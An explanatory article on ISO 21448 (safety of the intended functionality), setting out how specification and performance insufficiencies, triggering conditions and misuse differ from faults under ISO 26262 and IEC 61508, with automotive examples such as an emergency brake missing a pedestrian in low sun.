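# Specification and performance insufficiencies: hazards without component faults under ISO 21448

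## How can a vehicle be dangerous when nothing in it is broken?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of automotive safety engineering concerned with vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works as built. Its central document, the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are either an incomplete or wrong specification or a technical capability that falls short. Hazards caused by defects, such as a cracked solder joint or a software bug, fall under functional safety and an older standard, ISO 26262.

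Functional safety is easier to grasp than SOTIF because it fits the everyday idea that machines hurt people when something in them breaks. SOTIF starts with cases where a machine is dangerous even though nothing in it has broken.

### An emergency brake that does not brake

Imagine a car with an automatic emergency brake. A camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead. A pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled photographs, finds the positions of people in each image. A control program uses those positions to work out whether the car is about to hit someone and, if so, applies the brakes. One evening a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and the car drives on without braking.

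Years of vibration may have cracked a solder joint in the camera, so that no images reach the computer. Engineers call this a random hardware fault, meaning one that arises unpredictably during the hardware's life, so an identical car may have an intact joint.

Perhaps the control program has a bug. Its list has room for eight pedestrians, and a coding error empties the list whenever a ninth comes into view. Nine people were at the crossing. This is a systematic fault. The programmers introduced it during development, every car with that software version has it, and the same scene will trigger it every time.

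A car may fail to detect a pedestrian when the sun is just above the road behind them. The camera produces the image its data sheet specifies for such light, the program runs as written, and the detector performs the calculation fixed by its training, but the result contains no pedestrian. A mechanic who tested every part of the car afterwards would find nothing to replace. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras as intrinsically sensitive to glare, bad weather and sudden changes of light.

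### From fault to hazard in ISO 26262

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 and the second in 2018. The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines its scope as hazards caused by the "malfunctioning behaviour" of these systems. Part 1 also sets out the vocabulary for the whole series, and a few of its definitions are the most important.

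A fault is an "abnormal condition" that can make an element or the whole item fail, according to the Part 1 definition reproduced in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021). The item is the system under analysis, here the whole emergency brake. An element is anything inside it that engineers can single out, from a complete subsystem down to one hardware part or software unit. A fault may show up as an error, a discrepancy between a value the system computes, observes or measures and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, the "termination of an intended behavior" because a fault has manifested itself.

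With the cracked solder joint, the crack is the fault. The error is the difference between the empty image in the computer's memory and the street outside. The failure is that the camera stops delivering pictures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explains that a component's failure counts as a fault of the item that contains it. The camera's failure is thus a fault of the emergency brake, and the emergency brake's failure is that it doesn't brake. Whether that failure becomes a hazard depends on the surroundings. A failed emergency brake hurts nobody on an empty road. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that jerks, which becomes dangerous when the vehicle is starting to cross an intersection.

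The coding bug leads to failure in the same way but has a different origin. ISO attributes systematic faults to "design or specification issues" and classes all software faults as systematic. *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, a guide from the engineering company eInfochips, defines a systematic fault as one whose failure appears "in a deterministic way" and can be prevented only by process or design measures. Engineers have to find the bug in the eight-pedestrian list by reviewing the code or testing it with nine pedestrians, because adding a second computer with the same program would not reduce the risk.

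Duplication does help against random hardware faults, and Part 10 gives a worked example. The safety goal is that an airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. Designers can meet this goal with two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits that must both close before the airbag inflates. One broken sensor then cannot set it off. The rigour required for such a goal depends on its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade from A to D that engineers derive from how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how well the people involved could still control it.

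When a detector misses a pedestrian on a crossing in low sun, there is an error, in the sense of a discrepancy between its output and the actual scene. But it is hard to find a fault, the abnormal condition that is supposed to start the chain. The sun is low every evening, and the camera and software have not changed since they were made. Without a fault there can be no failure either, because the definition of failure requires one.

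Malfunctioning behaviour is a wider term. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives its definition as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". Failing to brake for a pedestrian could count as unintended behaviour, because the designers surely intended the car to brake. Whether it does depends on what counts as the design intent, which analysts disagree about. The usual reading is the narrower one in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), under which functional safety covers hardware and software faults or errors only where they make the item deviate from its intended behaviour.

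ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so under that standard a car that drives at a pedestrian because of low sun presents no hazard. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) traces this odd result to a deliberate choice in ISO 26262, which narrows the general definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, "potential source of harm", to suit its own scope.

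Outside the standards, people use "fault" more loosely. Possenti and colleagues follow the habit of machine perception researchers and apply it to fog and rain as well as dead pixels, but they note that external conditions like fog and rain are not sensor faults in the strict ISO sense.

### The assumption that the design is safe

The narrow scope rests on an assumption about the intended functionality, which is what the makers have specified the vehicle to do. For the emergency brake, that is roughly to brake when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO writes that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. Koopman and Widen criticize this approach for taking for granted that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

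The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) explicitly excluded the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them, and listed adaptive cruise control among the examples. Part 10 of the second edition retains this exclusion.

This limit was reasonable for much of a car's electronics. An airbag controller measures deceleration, a quantity inside the car, and engineers have long experience of which decelerations mean a crash. ISO 21448 is not intended for existing functions such as airbags and stability control, because trusted methods for verifying them already exist. The driver was also watching the road and could notice if a system's intended behaviour did not suit an unusual situation.

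Driver assistance systems do part of the driver's job of watching the road. An automatic emergency brake has to detect whether a person is in front of the car from pixel brightness values, in any weather and at any hour, and engineers cannot list in advance every scene it will meet. Koopman and Widen note that there are also physical limits, since not every radar pulse produces a return, sensors have a finite range, and some objects are hidden behind others. According to ISO, a fault-free system can also behave dangerously because its algorithms are not robust to variations in their input, or because it makes decisions that people around the vehicle do not expect. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly in systems that use machine learning.

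Automated driving then removes the person who might have stepped in. ISO 26262 gives a hazard a lower integrity level if it can be controlled, traditionally by a driver, and Koopman and Widen consider that part of the scheme potentially problematic for vehicles without one. They also describe a case in which the designers' intention was itself at fault. The makers of one driving automation system had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, against traffic law, and the system became the subject of a US safety recall even though it worked as they intended.

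Functional safety measures do little when a working camera misses a pedestrian because of low sun. A second camera of the same type keeps the emergency brake working if a solder joint cracks in the first, but the sun's glare affects both cameras. Reviewing the code will not reveal the problem either. It might help to add a different kind of sensor, restrict when the function operates, or do extensive driving and simulation in bad light to find out how often the detector misses people.

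### How ISO 21448 came about

Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, reported that the engineers who developed ISO 26262 began work on SOTIF because a system with compliant hardware and bug-free software could still be unsafe on the road. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, they first meant the new material to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, but its scope and complexity held up the revision of the whole series, and it became a separate document.

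That document was ISO/PAS 21448:2019. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary publication that ISO can issue while it is still preparing a full standard. ISO (2019) aimed it chiefly at emergency intervention systems, such as the brake in the example, and at driver assistance of levels 1 and 2. On this widely used scale of driving automation, a human driver supervises throughout up to level 2. From level 3 the system itself drives, under limited conditions at levels 3 and 4 and everywhere at level 5. ISO warned that these higher levels might need additional measures.

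The full standard followed in June 2022. It extends to driving automation levels 1 to 5 and adds a clause on what manufacturers should do after the function is released to customers. ISO also revised the definitions, in particular to clarify its model of how hazards arise. A hazard is now a potential source of harm "caused by the hazardous behavior at the vehicle level". This definition doesn't mention malfunction, so the car that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun now presents a hazard under the standard.

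ISO 21448 leaves faults to ISO 26262 and hacking to a separate cybersecurity standard. A table in its introduction shows which standard covers each cause of hazardous events, with a separate row assigning the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they call for different measures.

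Both standards may change. ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision. According to ISO's schedule, the comment period on a working draft of the next edition of ISO 26262 Part 1 closed in March 2026.

### Parts, vehicle and surroundings

Analysts who apply ISO 21448 work at both the element level, where they examine the output of a single part such as the camera or the detector, and the vehicle level, where they examine how the whole car behaves on the road. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an element with an insufficiency produces an erroneous output under particular conditions of the scene, such as when an object detector misses an object, and this output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Not every erroneous output has this effect. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one image but detects the same person in the next, a fraction of a second later,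 the braking may be unaffected.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system is specified to work. It may limit the type of road, the speed, the weather or the time of day. The system has to cope with a low sun if its ODD includes driving towards one; otherwise, someone or something has to detect the low sun and keep the system from relying on its camera. In aviation, the pilot makes that judgement and is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that in a car without a driver, this responsibility falls by default to the automated system, which also needs a safe response when conditions change suddenly and put it outside its ODD.

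The pedestrian detector is a learned component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that the behaviour of such a component is determined essentially by the data it is trained on, whereas that of a conventional algorithm is determined essentially by instructions. In supervised learning, the method the paper concentrates on, developers collect examples that each pair an input *x* with the desired answer *u*, such as a street scene with the positions of the people in it. They choose a family of functions *h*<sub>θ</sub> with adjustable parameters θ, and an optimisation procedure alters θ until *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) comes close to *u* across the examples, which are only a sample of what the camera will see.

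A reviewer can still check the code that runs the network, and in the low-sun case that code is correct. But no line of it describes a pedestrian, and usually no document describes one in terms of brightness values either. The requirement may have been only "detect pedestrians". Training determined everything more specific, including how the network handles a dark figure against a bright sky.

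## How does ISO 21448:2022 define the two kinds of insufficiency?

In entry 3.8, ISO (2022) defines "functional insufficiency" only by reference to its two kinds, "insufficiency of specification" (3.12) and "performance insufficiency" (3.22).

Entries 3.12 and 3.22 differ only in their opening words, which refer to a specification in 3.12 and a limitation of technical capability in 3.22. Under both definitions, the specification or limitation must contribute to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to deal with certain kinds of misuse, "when activated by one or more triggering conditions". A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario, such as a low sun, that sets off the system's reaction.

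### The specification

Entry 3.12 opens with "specification, possibly incomplete", and ISO gives two examples. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle in front too closely because the specification of the headway distance, the gap between the two, is incomplete. Perhaps the engineers specified a gap for dry roads but not for wet ones. In the second, a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not in the specification.

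Both examples are gaps, and Koopman and Widen accordingly summarise the whole class as incomplete requirements. The word "possibly" makes the class wider, because a specification can cover every situation and still be wrong about one of them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of engineers specifying a braking level that is too weak for a given scenario.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines a car that a person drives remotely over a data connection and that brakes if the connection drops. This fallback rule covers every loss of connection, but sudden braking in traffic can cause a rear-end collision, and in the paper's simulation this was likely enough to matter. The paper therefore treats a fallback that cannot deal safely with foreseeable situations as a specification insufficiency.

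Under a note to entry 3.12, the specification also includes requirements that engineers derive from the original specification, from the assumptions of other systems or elements, or from systematic safety analyses. ISO acknowledges that many organisations would not call these requirements "the specification".

In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models could write derived requirements of this kind. They used 58 examples by human experts from a public case study of Apollo, an automated driving system. In one example, the camera's obstacle detection and tracking gets worse in moderate rain, and the experts require that this not lead to a wrong estimate of the state of vehicles or other obstacles. Engineers can write such a requirement only once they know or suspect how the camera behaves in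 rain. Under ISO's note, it is still part of the specification, so leaving it out can be a specification insufficiency of the system, even though the requirement concerns a limit in the capability of one element.

ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality", which excludes anything the engineers meant but never wrote down. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that society's demands, the engineers' intention and the resulting specification can all differ.

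### The technical capability

The definition of performance insufficiency (entry 3.22) begins with "limitation of the technical capability". ISO's examples are limited calculation performance, limited sensor perception range and limited actuation. For example, a computer may take too long to process a crowded scene, or the steering may not turn the wheels fast enough for an evasive manoeuvre.

Every sensor and computer has limitations, and the definition sets no threshold for how severe one must be. Under the second half of the entry, a limitation counts as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to danger. A camera that cannot make out a person beyond 60 metres therefore has no performance insufficiency in a car that only parks itself at walking pace, but the same camera may well have one on a country road. Whether the camera achieves the range on its data sheet makes no difference.

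Under ISO 21448, these limitations can lie in electronics or in elements of "other technologies" that matter to safety. The standard's introduction mentions the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera, and the place where a sensor is mounted, since vibration there can make the sensor's output noisy.

A known limitation can be part of a car's "intended behaviour". In a note on this term, ISO says that intended behaviour is what the developer considers nominal given the inherent limits of the components and technology, and that it might not match what the driver expects.

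The two kinds of insufficiency joined by "or" in entry 3.8 can overlap. For example, a detector that recognises vehicles too late for motorway speeds has a limited range, which resembles ISO's own example of a performance insufficiency. But *STEAM & MoSAFE* lists a detection range poorly chosen for the operational design domain as a specification insufficiency. Both descriptions fit the standard's wording.

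### Known, unknown and potential insufficiencies

According to ISO 21448, an insufficiency of either kind can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. For example, a car's detector may overlook people carrying umbrellas from the day the car goes on sale, but nobody may discover this insufficiency until three years later.

Both definitions require a weakness to contribute to hazardous behaviour, so a weakness for which nobody has established such a contribution does not yet qualify. ISO suggests calling it a "potential functional insufficiency". For example, if engineers know that their detector is poor at recognising people in wheelchairs but have not worked out whether the car would still brake in time, that weakness is a potential insufficiency. The umbrella problem, by contrast, was an actual insufficiency that nobody knew about. Much of the analysis in a SOTIF project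 consists of listing potential insufficiencies and finding out which are actual ones.

That depends on recognising hazardous behaviour, which ISO does not define. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* shows that the obvious ways of defining it are circular. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour. The standard's diagrams present hazardous behaviour as behaviour that results from a functional insufficiency and can lead to a hazard. A functional insufficiency, in turn, is something that contributes to hazardous behaviour.

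The paper avoids circular definitions by starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines independently as physical injury or damage to people's health. It then defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. The remaining definitions can be built on these.

A project can also decide for itself when a behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO allows an acceptance criterion, the measure of whether a risk is tolerable, to consist of physical parameters that define this point. For example, a manufacturer might decide that unneeded braking is hazardous above a certain deceleration. As a result, two manufacturers with different thresholds could examine identical detectors, and only one of them would find an insufficiency.

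### Misuse

Under both definitions, a specification or a limitation also qualifies if it contributes to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, "reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse". Misuse here means using the car in a way its maker did not intend.

Misuse is direct if it could help cause the hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a driver who switches on a motorway function in a town, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. ISO treats such misuse as a potential triggering condition, like glare or rain. Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour but makes the consequences worse. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 system does not cause its steering errors but cannot correct them.

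ISO illustrates the second branch with a car that has a level 2 motorway assistant and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A functional insufficiency in the elements that sense the road makes the car follow a wrong path under some triggering condition. Another, in the driver-monitoring camera, stops the system from noticing an inattentive driver under a different triggering condition. Harm requires both conditions to be present while the driver is inattentive. The camera has no influence on the car's path, so its weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only because of the second branch.

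Analysts often leave out this branch. *STEAM & MoSAFE* omits it, as does *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024), which examines a trajectory planner.

### From a road sign to a rear-end collision

ISO illustrates the term "triggering condition" with a car on a motorway whose automatic emergency braking misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard for some seconds. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the misidentification. ISO does not specify one, but the sign could stand on the outside of a bend, where it is briefly straight ahead of the car. ISO says the braking system has a performance insufficiency and suggests low accuracy of perception or misclassification by the algorithm.

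At element level, the detector's insufficiency has no effect until the car reaches the bend, where the triggering condition activates it and the detector reports a vehicle where there is a sign. This report is an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects, "ghost" objects and wrongly predicted trajectories as other examples. The control program then brakes, as it should when the detector reports a stationary vehicle. In a more complex system, the error may pass through several elements before it affects the car's motion. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes how errors in perception can cause errors in predicting what other road users will do, which can then cause errors in planning.

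The chain reaches the vehicle level only when the car brakes. Hard braking on an open motorway is the hazardous behaviour, and the resulting hazard is a car slowing sharply in fast traffic for no visible reason. The two are hard to tell apart in this case. The preliminary specification (ISO, 2019) gave a rear collision as the consequence of such braking, since a following vehicle might be unable to brake in time. Without a following vehicle, the braking hurts nobody. The 2022 diagrams treat that vehicle, and its driver's inability to avoid the crash, as factors that contribute to the harm but are not its source.

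The surroundings thus enter the chain twice, first by activating the insufficiency and then by turning the car's behaviour into an injury. *STEAM & MoSAFE* separates these two roles. An obstacle's colour can affect whether a camera-based detector finds it, but not how harmful it is to fail to brake. Road friction affects the outcome of braking without changing the image. The presence of an obstacle plays both roles, because the detector could not miss it, nor the car hit it, if it were not there.

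Conrad and Schildbach describe a triggering condition with several parts. In their example, a combined lane-centring and cruise control system uses a radar with a limited field of view. This insufficiency becomes active when the road curves and a slower vehicle is ahead in the same lane. The radar then detects that vehicle late, and the car brakes too late to avoid hitting it. Without the triggering condition, the car behaves as intended with the same radar.

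*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* describes triggering conditions as external factors. ISO's wording is a little broader. A triggering condition is a condition of a scenario, a scenario is made up of scenes, and a scene can include the state of the car itself, such as its tyre pressure or a failure in one of its parts. The reasoning in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of how to find triggering conditions, accordingly favours placing them in the part of its model of the system and its controls that represents the vehicle in its surroundings.

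When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency at vehicle level, it leads to hazardous behaviour without an output insufficiency in between. For example, if the specified headway is too short for a wet road, the car will be too close to the one in front even if the radar measures the gap correctly and the control program holds it exactly.

Both kinds of insufficiency can occur in a single scene. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* describes an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can observe the load of a vehicle ahead only to a limited extent, which is a performance insufficiency. The ice activates it, and the car fails to increase its distance. The paper stresses that such omissions are also behaviour and make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. When the ice starts to fall, it activates a specification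 insufficiency, because the engineers have specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for this case. The car may swerve dangerously or endanger a vehicle in the next lane, and better sensors would not correct the manoeuvre.

### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

ISO calls an element's functional insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it. The insufficiency is multiple-point if, once activated, it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with insufficiencies of other elements. The same insufficiency can be either, depending on the system's architecture.

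If a car brakes based on its camera alone, mistaking a road sign for an obstacle is a single-point insufficiency. The designers could add a radar and let the car brake only if both sensors report an obstacle. The camera's mistake would then cause unneeded braking only if the radar also wrongly reported an obstacle, perhaps because of a strong reflection from the metal sign, so the camera's insufficiency would become a multiple-point one.

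The new rule has the opposite effect for the pedestrian in low sun. If both sensors must agree before the car brakes, a miss by either one prevents braking, so each sensor's tendency to miss people is a single-point insufficiency. Whether an insufficiency is single-point therefore depends on the hazardous behaviour being analysed as well as on the architecture.

ISO's 2019 text gives an example in which a second system compensates for a missed detection. An object detection algorithm recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. A separate collision mitigation system, with its own sensing and processing, brakes the car. In the 2022 standard's terms, the first algorithm's insufficiency is multiple-point, because the car hits the skateboarder only if the second system also falls short.

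However, a multiple-point insufficiency is not necessarily a remote danger. The definition includes the phrase "one or more triggering conditions", so a single condition may activate all the insufficiencies involved. The 2019 text mentions a snowstorm that blinds every perception sensor at once.

### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2022

ISO introduced the two-way division after its 2019 specification, which used the phrase "functional insufficiencies" in its definition of SOTIF but did not define it. The only related term the specification defined was "performance limitation". The draft of the full standard that ISO put to a vote in January 2021 contained both classes, and the wording changed again before publication.

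| | 2019 specification | 2021 draft | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification class | None defined | "Insufficiency of specification" | "Insufficiency of specification" |
| Capability class | "Performance limitation" | "Performance limitation" | "Performance insufficiency" |
| Link between a specification insufficiency and hazardous behaviour | No such entry | "Leading to" | "Contributing to" |
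| Foreseeable misuse in the main definitions | A separate cause of hazards, beside functional insufficiencies | Not in the entry on specifications | An inability to handle indirect misuse is part of both kinds |

In 2019 ISO defined performance limitations as "insufficiencies in the implementation of the intended functionality". Its examples were incomplete perception of the scene, an insufficient decision algorithm and insufficient performance of actuation. Implementation is what engineers build to fulfil a specification, so there was no term for a flaw in the specification itself. The introduction did mention hazardous behaviour that the intended functionality or a performance limitation might cause. An analyst who found a badly chosen headway in 2019 could therefore have argued that it was within the document's scope, but would have had no defined class for it.

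The 2019 text already included the misread road sign, in almost the same words, as an example of what was then called a "triggering event", but it did not classify the weakness behind it. The 2022 text added the sentence that identifies this weakness as a performance insufficiency.

The change from "leading to" to "contributing to" matters for systems with several sensors. A camera that misreads signs does not lead to unnecessary braking if a radar has to confirm every obstacle. Under the draft's stricter verb, one could argue that a comparable weakness in a specification was not an insufficiency. Such a weakness can still contribute to hazardous behaviour, which is all the 2022 definitions require. The revision was not quite thorough, since functional insufficiencies still "lead to" hazardous behaviour "by definition" in a note to entry 3.8, which refers the reader to the two entries that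 no longer use that verb.

The treatment of misuse changed more deeply. In 2019 a hazard could come from a functional insufficiency or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons", so the sleeping driver counted as a separate cause. In 2022 ISO dropped misuse from the definition of SOTIF and made the system's inability to handle indirect misuse part of the definition of an insufficiency. Engineers now have to look for the weakness in the system that lets a driver fall asleep unnoticed.

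### Can a whole vehicle have a performance insufficiency?

ISO 21448:2022 gives two answers on whether a performance insufficiency can exist at the vehicle level. The scope clause lists only insufficiencies of specification "at the vehicle level", but lists both kinds for the electrical and electronic (E/E) elements. On this reading, only an element can have a performance insufficiency. But the first note to entry 3.8 mentions both kinds "at the vehicle level or the E/E elements of the system". *STEAM & MoSAFE* follows the note and allows both kinds at both levels.

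In the 2021 draft, the note matched the scope clause and allowed only specification insufficiencies at vehicle level. ISO then rewrote the note but changed only the name of the second class in the scope clause. A note to entry 3.22 still suggests the earlier reading, since it says that performance insufficiencies are considered for elements.

Suppose a car needs 70 metres to stop from its top permitted speed, but its camera and detector recognise pedestrians at 60 metres. The brakes and the camera both perform as their suppliers promised. Under the note to entry 3.8, an analyst can record that the vehicle as a whole cannot stop within the distance at which it recognises pedestrians. Under the scope clause, the analyst has to attribute the problem either to an element, meaning the camera's range or the strength of the brakes, or to the specification, on the grounds that the car's capabilities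 are acceptable but the permitted speed is too high. The choice affects who has to act, because a camera supplier can extend the range but usually has no say over how fast the car may go. ISO has kept the scope clause's wording in the entry for its working draft of the next edition, dated July 2026.

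## Is a functional insufficiency a systematic fault under another name?

In the introduction to the 2022 standard, ISO acknowledges that one "could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults". When the emergency brake's detector misses a pedestrian in low sun, the weakness dates from development, every car with that software has it, and the same image will produce the same miss each time. Systematic faults share these properties, including the bug that empties the pedestrian list when a ninth person appears.

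ISO first made this concession in 2022. In the preliminary specification of 2019, it had called functional safety and SOTIF "distinct and complementary aspects of safety". In the 2022 text, ISO removed the word "distinct" but still called them complementary.

### Why ISO separates them anyway

ISO argues that functional insufficiencies need their own measures, and that ISO 26262 covers only deviations from an intended functionality that is presumed safe.

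Functional insufficiencies and systematic faults can require different measures, but that alone does not make them different in kind. The measures in ISO 21448 include changing what a sensor must achieve, restricting when the function operates, handing control back to the driver, running long road tests and monitoring after sale. A programmer who finds the bug in the pedestrian list corrects the code and needs none of these. However, cracked solder joints and software bugs also need different measures from each other, and ISO 26262 classifies both as faults.

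The measures also overlap. In 2019 ISO named redundancy and diversity among the ways to deal with performance limitations, and both are old functional safety techniques. In 2022 it defined the fallback as a response to either a failure or a detected functional insufficiency. The driver or the system takes over the driving or brings the car to a low-risk state. A note describes the safe state of ISO 26262 as analogous to that low-risk state.

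Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW developed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They agree that faults and performance problems need different measures, but they found that large parts of the development work are identical or can be unified, and that keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra effort. Their hazard analysis starts without distinguishing causes. A software error, a flipped hardware bit and a wrong classification by a trained model can all make a car brake unnecessarily, and for most hazardous behaviours of a level 3 system they could not rule out any type of cause.

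Werling and colleagues think the separation works up to level 2, because a driver can help. In their lane-keeping example, a simple limiter on steering force prevents violent swerves, and engineers can build it under ISO 26262 without complex perception. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so a target such as one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and road tests can confirm it under ISO 21448. At level 3 and above, the driver is much less of a safeguard, and the same perception components need both very few faults and very good performance.

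The argument that special measures justify a separate category has a further problem with specification insufficiencies. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds general guidelines in ISO 21448 for identifying performance insufficiencies, but no reference to a method for specification insufficiencies. The standard does mention systematic analyses from which engineers derive requirements, so it does not ignore the problem. But if the argument were right, one would expect more special measures for specification insufficiencies, since they are one of the category's two types.

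A better reason is that ISO 26262 presumes the intended functionality is safe. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with potholes. Unless the system definition requires the car to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, an analysis under ISO 26262 will find no malfunctioning behaviour connected with potholes, and the engineers will derive no safety requirement. A car that hits a pothole at full speed is then doing what its makers specified, so comparing it with its specification cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

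However, this reason covers only mistakes in the intended functionality. Braking for pedestrians is a safe intended function, and a car that fails to brake for them in low sun deviates from it. By ISO's own description, ISO 26262 covers hazards from such deviations if a fault causes them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* accordingly treats the functional insufficiencies of components as the subject of both standards, but notes that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough.

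The scope clause of ISO 21448 makes this overlap a problem because it excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series". If the detector's weakness were such a fault, the standard would not apply to one of the main problems it was written for. ISO clearly does not intend that, so the boundary depends largely on how "covered" is interpreted. Possenti and colleagues assign sensor problems by root cause. Firmware crashes fall under ISO 26262, and light scattered by airborne particles falls under ISO 21448. A few cases are harder to assign. If a fractured lens lets moisture condense inside a camera, both standards are involved, and miscalibration due to ageing may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis.

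### Systematic failures in IEC 61508

Outside the car industry, safety engineers have long used fewer categories. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies to systems from chemical plants to railway signalling, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, quotes the definitions from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware.

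A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". The only way to eliminate it is to change the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or another factor behind it. The 2014 entry *systematic failure* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has the same wording, although Ladkin points out that another part of the dictionary, by a different committee, defines the term differently.

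One note to the 2010 definition gives human error in "the safety requirements specification" as an example of a cause. Another divides all failures of a safety-related system into random hardware failures and systematic failures, so there is no third category for an insufficiency. These definitions may change, as a third edition is in preparation. According to *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, from the Albanian standards body DPS, the final draft of Part 2 reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026.

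*Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis might show that lifting the cover by more than 5 mm must activate a brake, and that the blade must stop within one second. Suppose the analysts got the time wrong, and an operator can reach the blade in half a second and loses a finger even though the brake meets its specification. The guide lists incorrect specifications and omissions from the safety requirements among the origins of dangerous failures, alongside software errors and hardware breakdowns, so engineers in this tradition need no new term for the wrong stopping time. ISO's example of a car that follows too closely because of an incomplete headway specification is the same sort of mistake.

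This view is older than the published standard. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia discusses the draft of what became IEC 61508 and gives errors in the requirements specification as an example of systematic faults. It also mentions inadequate protection against environmental conditions such as humidity as a possible cause of failure in an electronic input card.

The missed pedestrian fits the IEC definition well. Engineers can replay the recorded image and get the same miss, and according to one of the definition's notes, simulating the cause can induce a systematic failure. A new camera of the same type will not help. They have to retrain the detector, add a radar or keep the function switched off at that hour, all of which are changes to the design or the operating procedures. Since no hardware has degraded, the failure must be systematic rather than a random hardware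 failure. The cause may be an error in the specification if the safety requirements never mentioned low sun; otherwise it lies somewhere in the design.

The IEC's examples of causes are human errors. Glare is a physical phenomenon, but people selected the camera, the training data and the conditions in which the brake may operate. The case for calling the insufficiency a systematic fault is weaker where no available sensor would have done better.

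Werling and colleagues write that outside the car industry, functional safety includes sensor insufficiencies, and defining a safe intended functionality is an important aspect of it. They consider the usual automotive terms misleading from level 3 upwards and avoid both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality". They also object to describing a sensor problem as a matter of intended functionality, because "the intended behavior of the system is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian".

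### Specification faults in the dependability taxonomy

Computer scientists who study dependability, meaning whether people can justifiably trust a system's service, reached a similar position. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". This is much broader than the definition in ISO 26262, because the cause doesn't have to be abnormal.

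On their account, a service can fail because it does not comply with the functional specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". In the second case, the system does what the specification requires but the result is unacceptable, and its users have uncovered a "specification fault". Such a fault may be an omission, like the uncommon road sign missing from the specification in ISO's example, or a commission, like a specified braking level that is too weak.

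Avizienis and colleagues can count these cases as failures because they compare the service with what people intend the system to do, rather than with the written description of that function. ISO 21448 makes the opposite choice when it defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality". Avizienis and colleagues accept that, as a result of their choice, failures "can be subjective and disputable", and people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences.

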